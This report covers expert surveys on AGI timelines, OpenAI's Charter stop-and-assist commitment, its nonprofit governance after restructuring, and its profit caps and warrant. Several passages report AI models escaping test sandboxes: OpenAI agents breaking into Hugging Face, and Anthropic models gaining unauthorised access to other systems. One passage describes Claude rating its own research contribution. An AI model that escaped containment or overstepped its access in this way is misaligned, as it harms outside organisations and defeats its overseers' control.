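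The researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. For full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, compared with 2164. The gap between tasks and occupations is odd, because a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every job. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation also depends on businesses adopting the machines, but adoption would have to take 69 years to explain the gap. It seems more likely that many respondents reacted differently to the word "occupation".

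Forecasts for the same milestone can differ by ten to fifteen years depending on whether a survey asks for the year in which a given probability is reached or for the probability by a given year. So 2047 is only a rough estimate of what researchers believed. The shift from 2060 is more trustworthy, because the questions hardly changed between the two surveys. The obvious explanation for the shift is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime.

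These results give a rough idea of how unusual the lab founders' timelines were. In 2022, three years after OpenAI capped its investors' profits, a typical AI researcher expected machines that could do everything better than people to be almost four decades away. Investors who shared this view would have thought they were giving up very little by agreeing to terms that applied only after AGI. But the surveys did not include investors, and those who put money into OpenAI may have been more optimistic than most researchers.

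The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

A survey of researchers published in October 2025 used answers from October 2023. Panels and forecasting websites update much faster. Metaculus, where anyone can submit predictions, has questions about AGI with detailed rules for deciding when it has arrived. Some of these rules require success at robotics. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates on such questions have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025.

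The Forecasting Research Institute launched a three-year panel in June 2025 that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records, mostly from tournaments. The experts took the task seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey and writing more than 460,000 words of explanation in the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

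Careful experts can be badly wrong about the near future. The panel's median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the set before the institute published the forecast. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the experts had expected this progress to take about five years.

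In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). This milestone is much narrower than AGI, but anyone can check whether a model has reached it.

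The wording of the panel's questions also caused problems. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any human software engineer and independently developing cures for cancer (*Introducing LEAP* repeats the figure). But the question had asked what share of the panel would later say that this description fitted best. Someone certain of rapid progress might still answer 60% if they expected the other panellists to disagree about the description. The institute corrected its report after a critic pointed this out. The critic's post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), also cites an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction, in which the median estimate was 5% when people were asked for a percentage, but 750,000 times smaller when they were asked for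 odds of one in some number and shown examples.

People who choose to forecast AI for fun tend to expect AGI sooner than researchers do. In one online survey about AI progress in 2025, the median participant expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The group predicted benchmark scores about right but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected AGI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, so one year of predictions was not enough to show which group was right about when AGI will arrive.

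| Survey | Who answered | What machines would do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people | Most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | AI researchers | Every task better than people | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task better than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | The same researchers | Every occupation better than people | 2116 |
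| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Volunteers | Every cognitive task better than people | 2030 |

The respondents in the first row, surveyed in 2012 and 2013, expected their milestone sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected theirs, partly because it was an easier one. The table therefore doesn't show a steady shift towards earlier dates.

### What people inside the labs believe

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published any survey of when their staff expect AGI. This is a serious gap, since employees are among the people most able to force a change in how a lab is run. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports responses from 51 experts, including staff from AGI labs, but the questions were about what labs should do, not when AGI would arrive.

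Conjecture, a small AI company, polled its own employees about when AGI would arrive (Conjecture, 2023). Only 18 gave usable answers, and most of them chose either 2030 or 2035. *Conjecture internal survey* says they were probably influenced by the Metaculus forecast, which was 2031 at the time. Even so, the two most popular answers within this small company were five years apart. One rough estimate is that 80% of employees at METR, which tests models rather than building them, had median forecasts for AGI before 2030.

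In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with its Claude Mythos Preview model, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses evidence from inside the company to argue that AI is speeding up AI development. If that is right, staff have good reason to expect AGI sooner. An outside researcher replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, whose full title adds that the author would then "radically shorten" their timelines. The author guesses that speeding up each researcher's work fivefold would double the overall pace of AI progress, while Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the boost it had observed. The two sides also disagree about whether employees can judge their own output.

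Leaders of the same company also disagree in public. At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei has suggested that a kind of AGI may already exist, while Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI better than humans at essentially everything was up to a few years away. At Google DeepMind, Shane Legg has for years given even odds of AGI by 2028, earlier than most of the range Hassabis gave in 2025. Different definitions explain some of this disagreement. But Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on the definition. It is therefore risky to attribute a single timeline to a company. A term in a charter or contract reflects the views of whoever had the power to insist on it, and they may have been in the minority.

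### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

By September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying that AGI had arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra he told reporters "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman presented this as his personal belief and left others to decide for themselves. Altman was slightly more guarded. Axios (2026) reported that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent things "in a way that matters", and that he told customers this was "a very AGI-like thing".

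OpenAI did not formally declare AGI. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when a reporter asked whether the company was doing so, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Without that trigger, his statements about AGI would not move any money.

He also had a loose definition to work with. The Next Web gives OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention economically valuable work. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that other specialists were unconvinced by the announcement.

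In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions while a person supervises. The figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it led or collaborated on more than 90% of it, according to 杨 in *Claude已"主导"Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*.

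IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic made the estimate. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and errors that the two models share could easily go uncorrected. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

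The estimate allows a partial check on Dario Amodei's forecasts. In January 2026 he wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously, which would mean between early 2027 and early 2028. By August Claude had moved quickly in that direction but had not reached full autonomy in any part of the job. Automation had also sped up research less than the 26% might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that month that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the pace had doubled.

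The same numbers show how hard it is to define a level of progress that should trigger a change in planning. Sarma and colleagues proposed in April that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines once AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. In August, Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold if "substantially" means that AI leads the work, but well past it if collaboration is enough.

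In December Altman argued for limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself without human help. He said on the a16z podcast that he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if developers pushed "the button on full RSI", Sanders reported. He wanted governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that they could still understand it and predict what would happen.

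## OpenAI's Charter and nonprofit control

The limits Altman called for in late 2026 would apply to every developer, whereas the commitment in OpenAI's April 2018 Charter applied only to OpenAI. OpenAI, then still a nonprofit with no investors to repay, promised to stop competing to build AGI if a suitable rival was close to building it first. The Charter suggested a probability and a number of years for judging how close a rival was.

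### What OpenAI promised in 2018

In its Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It feared that the last stretch before AGI would become a race that left developers too little time to make their systems safe. OpenAI would work out the details of this stop-and-assist commitment in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

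OpenAI could make AGI safer by dropping out of the race, because the leader would have more time for safety work. Suppose a rival is three months ahead of OpenAI and a year ahead of everyone else. The rival can spend at most three months on extra safety work without losing its lead. If OpenAI drops out, the rival can spend up to a year, with help from OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI could still fulfill its mission this way, because it wrote that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI.

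The Charter gives no date for AGI and describes the timeline as uncertain, so it isn't evidence that the founders expected AGI soon. A trigger based on probability is most useful to people who don't know when AGI will arrive. OpenAI also risked little by promising to stop competing. In 2018 it had no investors who would lose money if it stopped, and the day when it might have to seemed far away to most researchers.

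A better-than-even chance within two years is a demanding test. Suppose a director thinks a rival that has not yet built AGI has a 15% chance of doing so in any given year. Its chance of succeeding within two years is then 1 − 0.85² = 28%, well below the 50% threshold, even though the director's median estimate for its arrival is less than five years away. The yearly chance would have to exceed 29% to meet the test. Someone can therefore have a short timeline by most people's standards and still see no reason for OpenAI to stop.

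### Whose probability, and which rival

The Charter leaves open whose estimate counts. It could be the chief executive's, the board's, an outside panel's or the rival's own. Suppose the board decides, and its three directors put the rival's chance at 20%, 45% and 70%. The answer depends on how they combine these numbers, and it can change if the middle director moves from 45% to 55%:

| Rule | 20%, 45%, 70% | 20%, 55%, 70% |
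|---|---|---|
| Take the average | 45%, keep competing | 48%, keep competing |
| Stop if most directors are above 50% | One of three, keep competing | Two of three, stop |
| Stop only if all directors are above 50% | Keep competing | Keep competing |
| Stop if any director is above 50% | Stop | Stop |
| Take the average, counting the third director twice | 51%, stop | 54%, stop |

The last rule might seem fair if the third director is the only AI researcher on the board. With the revised estimates, the average and the majority lead to opposite answers. A board that had not chosen a rule beforehand would have to choose one knowing which answer it would produce, when the company's future depended on that answer.

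The Charter has no test for whether a project is value-aligned or safety-conscious. OpenAI would judge its competitor, and could keep competing if it found that competitor careless. A government project might qualify, since OpenAI wrote "project" rather than "company", but it is unclear whether a government would accept OpenAI's help.

The trigger works badly when several rivals are close to AGI. If three rivals each have a 30% chance of building it within two years, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³ = 66%. But the trigger would not apply, because no single rival is above 50%, and OpenAI would keep competing in the kind of race it was worried about.

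Even if one rival is clearly ahead, a 51% chance that it will build AGI within two years leaves a 49% chance that it won't. By then OpenAI would have given up its own programme, and the Charter has no provision for restarting it.

### Microsoft's veto

Dario Amodei, then a senior employee at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while the company was negotiating Microsoft's 2019 investment. His top demand was to preserve the commitment, which he called "merge and assist". Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. According to a New Yorker report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

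Amodei now runs a competitor, and the report relies partly on his notes. Eighty per cent also seems an exaggeration, because the Charter does not mention mergers, and OpenAI could stop competing and lend its researchers to a rival without merging with it. But handing over its models and computing would be much harder without Microsoft's consent. If the account is right, OpenAI needed money and so weakened the promise that depended most on forecasts, about a year after publishing it. According to Tech Brew's summary of the same report, insiders think the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

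### Reserving AGI for the nonprofit

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business much more tightly than it does now. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer explained in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, that the nonprofit's board managed the business and could order it to do anything. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, but the company's operating agreement put the charitable mission first.

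OpenAI also treated AGI differently from its other technology. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all if that was best for humanity. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers (including Whitmer) and former OpenAI staff, quotes this testimony in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and calls the later loss of this arrangement "poignant".

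The sooner investors expected AGI, the more this arrangement would have seemed to cost them. Even *Not For Private Gain* concedes that the arrangement might be hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the charity's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the charity would own a minority of the shares and pursue projects in health care, education and science. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that control over AGI was so central to the charity's purpose that its directors had no legal power to give it up. OpenAI told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a similar petition from charities and labour leaders contained "serious misconceptions".

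According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI explained the change in May 2025 by saying that its capped-profit structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did now that there were many AGI companies. This belief concerns the number of competitors rather than the date of AGI. A company that expects to be the only one with AGI has a reason to let a charity control the company. If several companies will have AGI, a charity that controls one of them cannot decide what happens to AGI, and restricting that company's profits may only help the others raise money.

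### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California forced OpenAI to keep part of the old structure. The table condenses Not For Private Gain's comparison:

| Term | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Manages the business | None | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
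| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Not mentioned | Kept along with the Charter |
| Majority of directors independent | Yes | Not required | Required |

Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock gives it the sole right to appoint directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or create most other classes of stock that can vote on directors.

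The Foundation can give up its Class N stock whenever its board chooses. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to the loss of its right to appoint directors. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, although a lawsuit under charity law would still be possible.

Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation had 26% of the shares when the deal closed. If it voted against a removal, the other stockholders would have needed about 90% of the remaining shares, which they could not reach without Microsoft's 27%.

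These rights are useful even to someone with no view about AGI. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity to fend off a takeover by Musk. Founders often use such rights to keep control. The attorneys general may have wanted the charity in charge for the sake of its mission, while OpenAI's leaders also had an interest in preventing a takeover.

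On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On everything else, they can balance the mission against profit, as any PBC's directors do. Bracy points out that the company's certificate of incorporation does not define safety and security. Lobbying against a safety law might fall outside those terms. Buying computing power to reach AGI faster could be a purely commercial decision, or a safety decision if it shortened the time available for testing.

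No public document settles whether the stop-and-assist commitment counts as a safety issue, but there is a good case that it does, because the Charter lists it under "Long-term safety." If it does, directors deciding whether to invoke it could not consider stockholders' financial losses.

### The power to halt a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The memorandum also provides for a contract that effectively gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract.

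The committee has used its powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified during Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested model delays. It had caused other delays by asking for more data, and nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports this testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance and notes that the public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

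The power to halt releases may come too late, because models can do damage before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that they were its own. In June its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests, but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it could have intervened if it had known. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems.

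This gap would be more serious if AI sped up AI research, as many people who expect AGI soon assume it will. A company might then use its most capable models internally for months before selling them, and a committee that reviewed only finished products would miss the most important decisions.

The committee had four part-time members in November 2025, and as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that it had its own staff. Whitmer worried that its members might lack the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions of dollars. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". If the other directors share this view, they may be reluctant to overrule the company.

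### Two boards with mostly the same directors

The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance", but it also makes those nine responsible for deciding whether to dismiss themselves. They owe a duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, and must also consider stockholders when they make ordinary business decisions for the company. The attorneys general responded by requiring annual training on these duties and, within a year, a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board.

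OpenAI met that second requirement in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded a research nonprofit and advised the US government on testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is keeping his government post but will recuse himself from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

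Christiano brought unusually urgent views to the committee. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his warnings that people could catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI in the near future, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Someone with that belief would probably be more willing to halt a release than someone who thinks the danger is decades away.

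*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics, describes Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI could have satisfied the attorneys general with a much less critical director. Still, he is only one member of a committee whose detailed rules are secret, and it is unclear whether he could stop anything without persuading his colleagues.

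The Foundation's spending fits poorly with its leaders' forecasts. Taylor presented the restructuring as a way to give the charity major resources before AGI arrived. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reports that in the summer of 2026 Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that it would call AGI by the end of the year. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, when it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That was under 1% of a stake worth almost $200 billion, while US law would require a private foundation to spend about 5%, or $10 billion. The difficulty of selling shares in an unlisted company quickly could explain the low spending, but not the late hiring. Either the directors don't share Altman's timeline or they haven't planned around it.

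### Is the Charter binding?

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the state's conditions, including that OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's wording is weaker and requires the company only to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use". A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

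OpenAI did not put the Charter in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind directors. The summary of Whitmer's podcast interview describes the commitment as still binding, but in a written statement his campaign welcomed the renewed promise and said that only the certificate could make it legally binding on the company. The attorneys general might sue if OpenAI openly abandoned the Charter, but they would find it much harder to prove that OpenAI had broken a promise whose details it never worked out.

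OpenAI might also be able to edit the Charter. Both states identify it by its web address, and California does not list Charter edits among the changes that require 21 days' notice. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover deleting the commitment. Nobody had tested this as of September 2026, when Not For Private Gain found the Charter still online with the commitment intact.

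### A new set of principles

OpenAI has since published principles that omit the stop-and-assist commitment. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, lists five: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The closest it comes to stop-and-assist is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI would then continue its work, whereas under the Charter it would give up its own attempt. The new document also includes no probability, deadline or test for which rivals deserve help.

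Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded from the omission that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the change, because Altman did not withdraw the Charter. He promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but the document does not explain why the commitment was left out. The day after the principles came out, OpenAI and Microsoft announced the end of their AGI clause, another provision tied to AGI.

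By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones. Eight months earlier, it had told Delaware that the company would follow the Charter's principles. The two sets are compatible on most subjects, but they differ on what an employee should do if a rival comes close to AGI.

### Had the trigger been met by March 2026?

According to an argument from March 2026, the Charter's trigger had already been met, so OpenAI should have stopped competing. The argument requires that AGI be more likely than not within two years, that a particular rival be close to building it, and that this rival be value-aligned and safety-conscious. Altman had called AGI "pretty close" in February, which supports a short timeline.

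Anthropic is the obvious rival for OpenAI to assist under its Charter. Its founders left OpenAI, and it gave trustees power over its board. According to Desmarais, it also refused that February to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, after which OpenAI signed a military contract of its own. But Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, which OpenAI could cite as a reason not to help. That objection would be strange, since OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face.

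OpenAI's best reply is that the commitment applies only when a rival is likely to build AGI first, whereas Altman's forecast was about AGI at OpenAI. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone builds AGI within two years and that, if someone does, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a 40% chance of being first. Anthropic's chance of building AGI first within two years is then only 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%.

The argument works better if "success" means building AGI at all, even in second place. If the two companies are a few months apart, the second will probably build AGI soon after the first, and Anthropic's chance of having it within two years could exceed 50%. But the previous sentence of the Charter is about a project that comes close "before we do", which favours reading "success" as building AGI first, since it would be odd for OpenAI to promise to stop competing while it was ahead.

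OpenAI could also dispute the timeline. Altman said "pretty close" without giving a probability or saying which definition of AGI he meant. The Charter's definition includes physical work, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought machines were unlikely to outperform people at every task by 2027. That milestone is harder than the Charter's, and the survey was old by March 2026, but a director could reasonably have put the probability well below 50%.

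The argument that the commitment made sense only when one project might dominate is weaker, because the commitment was supposed to reduce the danger of a crowded race. OpenAI gave the same reason in May 2025 for abandoning its capped-profit structure, but it agreed five months later to keep the Charter. The change in circumstances is a reason to rewrite the commitment openly, perhaps so that the leading companies would all slow down together.

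The trigger had probably not been met in March, judging by the public evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure, because that depends on private estimates of Anthropic's progress and on a rule for combining those estimates, which OpenAI may never have chosen. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September to confirm that it still accepts the commitment and to explain how it is preparing to carry it out.

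If taken literally, Brockman's statement that month that AGI had arrived would make the commitment obsolete, since no rival could then build AGI before OpenAI did. But he was using a looser definition of AGI than the Charter's.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a different approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want shared safety standards, with "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing successive levels of capability. This avoids some of the Charter's problems, because it depends on what models can do rather than on a forecast, and it would not require OpenAI to judge a competitor's values. It would also constrain OpenAI much less, since the company could keep competing as long as its safeguards were good enough. In a commentary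 with the same title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

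## Profit caps and the warrant that replaced them

The stop-and-assist commitment was for a future in which a rival got close to AGI first. If OpenAI got there itself, its profit caps would decide who received the money. From 2019 to 2025, investors could earn only a set multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above that. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares for everyone, including the nonprofit. The nonprofit also received a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if the share price rises far enough.

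### Who would get paid, and in what order

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019 and said it would agree on a cap with each investor in advance. It set the cap for the first round at 100 times the investment, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us", and expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress. It also capped employees' returns. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and staff.

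A first-round investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. The University of Michigan invested $20 million on similar terms, with a "target redemption value" of $2 billion, according to court documents from Musk's lawsuit. That value was the most the university could receive, although The Next Web describes it as a return the university has already made.

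Later investors accepted much lower caps. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Microsoft was not part of the first round, Fortune (2019) reported. By early 2023 it had invested about $13 billion and could receive up to $92 billion, about seven times as much. The table follows $10 million through both caps:

| What $10 million would earn without a cap | Investor's share, 100-fold cap | Nonprofit's share | Investor's share, sevenfold cap | Nonprofit's share |
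|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million | Nothing |
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing | $70 million | $430 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $70 million | $4.93 billion |

OpenAI did not publish the full order of payment, but press reports and court documents give the main steps:

1. Michigan and other early investors would receive their money before Microsoft, according to Particle's *Court Filing Shows Michigan's Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet Targeted $2 Billion* (2026).
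2. Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, Fortune (2023) reported.
3. Microsoft's share would fall to 49% until it reached its $92 billion limit.
4. Microsoft's shares would then revert to the nonprofit.
5. Once everyone else had reached their limits, all further profits would go to the nonprofit.

By these percentages, OpenAI would have had to pay out nearly $180 billion in profits before Microsoft reached its limit, on top of whatever the early investors received first. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put the combined limits for everyone under the 2023 agreement at $275 billion (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

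That total included a limited claim for the nonprofit itself. The agreement treated the nonprofit's intellectual property as an investment of $60.8 million and let it receive 100 times that, or $6.08 billion. Schizer pointed out that this was only about 2% of the total, and asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times more important. His comparison covers only the limited claim, however, and the nonprofit's main entitlement began after the first $275 billion.

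### What a cap implies about dates

A cap limits an investor's total return, so the highest possible yearly return depends on how long the investor waits. That wait could have been long, because OpenAI reserved the right to reinvest all its profits until it had created AGI, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023). In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI also said it hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI.

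| Cap | Yearly return if paid after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 58% | 26% | 17% |
| 7 times | 21% | 10% | 7% |

The first investors could wait 30 years and still do well. A sevenfold cap is much less attractive to someone who expects AGI to take 20 years, because they would earn at most 10% a year.

These are the best cases, and OpenAI might have failed. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of receiving the full 100-fold return and a 90% chance of losing everything. The average payout is ten times the investment, or 26% a year over 10 years but only 12% over 20. If the investor wants at least 15% a year, the decision depends on when they expect AGI. But a second investor who puts the chance of success at 20% would expect about 16% a year even over 20 years. Both might sign the same contract with very different timelines, so we can't infer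 from the cap alone when either expected AGI.

### Caps that grew by 20% a year

The Economist also reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not acknowledge the change at the time. Evidence at Musk's trial in May 2026 confirmed the change, at least for Microsoft. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board described a $92 billion limit that would rise with inflation, and by a further 20% a year from 2025, until Microsoft had received the full amount.

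Leaving inflation aside, a cap that grows at this rate doubles in 3.8 years and grows about sixfold in ten. Microsoft's limit would have reached roughly $570 billion after ten increases. The first increase would have added $18 billion. If OpenAI paid Microsoft less than that in the first year, Microsoft would end the year further from its limit, and the nonprofit further from receiving the profits above it.

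When Musk's lawyer called these terms "not bad", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the lawyer should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" Microsoft could have lost its money, which justifies a generous limit, but it is less clear why the limit had to keep growing after 2025.

One effect of letting the cap grow 20% a year was to protect investors if AGI came late. Under a fixed cap, every year of delay lowers the highest annual return an investor can earn. With 20% growth, that maximum never falls below 20%. The nonprofit would lose little from this if OpenAI made enormous profits within a few years, but a great deal if the profits came in the 2040s. The people who wrote the term seem to have been unsure when AGI would arrive, but investors in ordinary companies also ask for returns that build up over time, so the term isn't strong evidence that anyone at Microsoft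 had an AGI timeline in mind.

### Why OpenAI dropped the caps

In a May 2025 letter published in *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), Altman promised "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". His reason was that there were now many AGI companies instead of one dominant effort. He could have changed his mind about the competition without changing his AGI timeline.

Altman's argument depends on OpenAI's need for capital. If many companies sell AGI, competition will probably reduce each one's profits. OpenAI's investors would then be less likely to reach their caps, so the caps would cost them less. But competition makes caps harder to keep mainly because investors can buy uncapped shares in a rival instead.

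There is direct evidence that investors were pressing for change. According to Obsolete, investors in OpenAI's last two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if the company didn't free itself from nonprofit control by certain deadlines. A $30 billion investment by SoftBank also depended on OpenAI becoming a for-profit, according to The Daily Upside. OpenAI announced in the same month that the nonprofit would stay in control, so dropping the caps may have been a way to give investors part of what they wanted. Some readers who discussed Altman's letter online suspected this. One argued that Altman would say there were many AGI companies whether or not he believed it, because saying so made fundraising easier and made OpenAI look less like a monopoly.

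The order of events also favours the explanation that OpenAI needed money. By January 2023, it had agreed to let Microsoft's cap grow, more than two years before Altman gave his reason for dropping the caps. The cap multiples had fallen between 2019 and 2023, as OpenAI said they would, but the company was already loosening the limits when it needed Microsoft's largest investment, of $10 billion.

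Beliefs about AGI timelines may still have contributed. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. An investor who believed him would have expected more profit above the cap, and so had more reason to want the caps removed. This fits the prediction that companies will weaken promises to share a windfall as the windfall becomes more likely. But OpenAI's growing business could have made investors equally keen to remove the caps, even if none of them had thought about AGI.

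### The stake and the warrant

When the 2025 recapitalisation closed, the OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Everyone's shares now rise and fall in value together, with no cap on gains. Nadella acknowledged in court that Microsoft owned more of the business than the nonprofit did, and said this was because Microsoft had taken a risk (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

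The warrant gives the Foundation additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold when the 15-year warrant expires in October 2040. OpenAI says the Foundation will get more shares the further the price is above that level, but it has not published the formula. To rise tenfold in 15 years, the price would have to grow by about 17% a year. At that rate, the first investors would have reached their 100-fold cap in 30 years.

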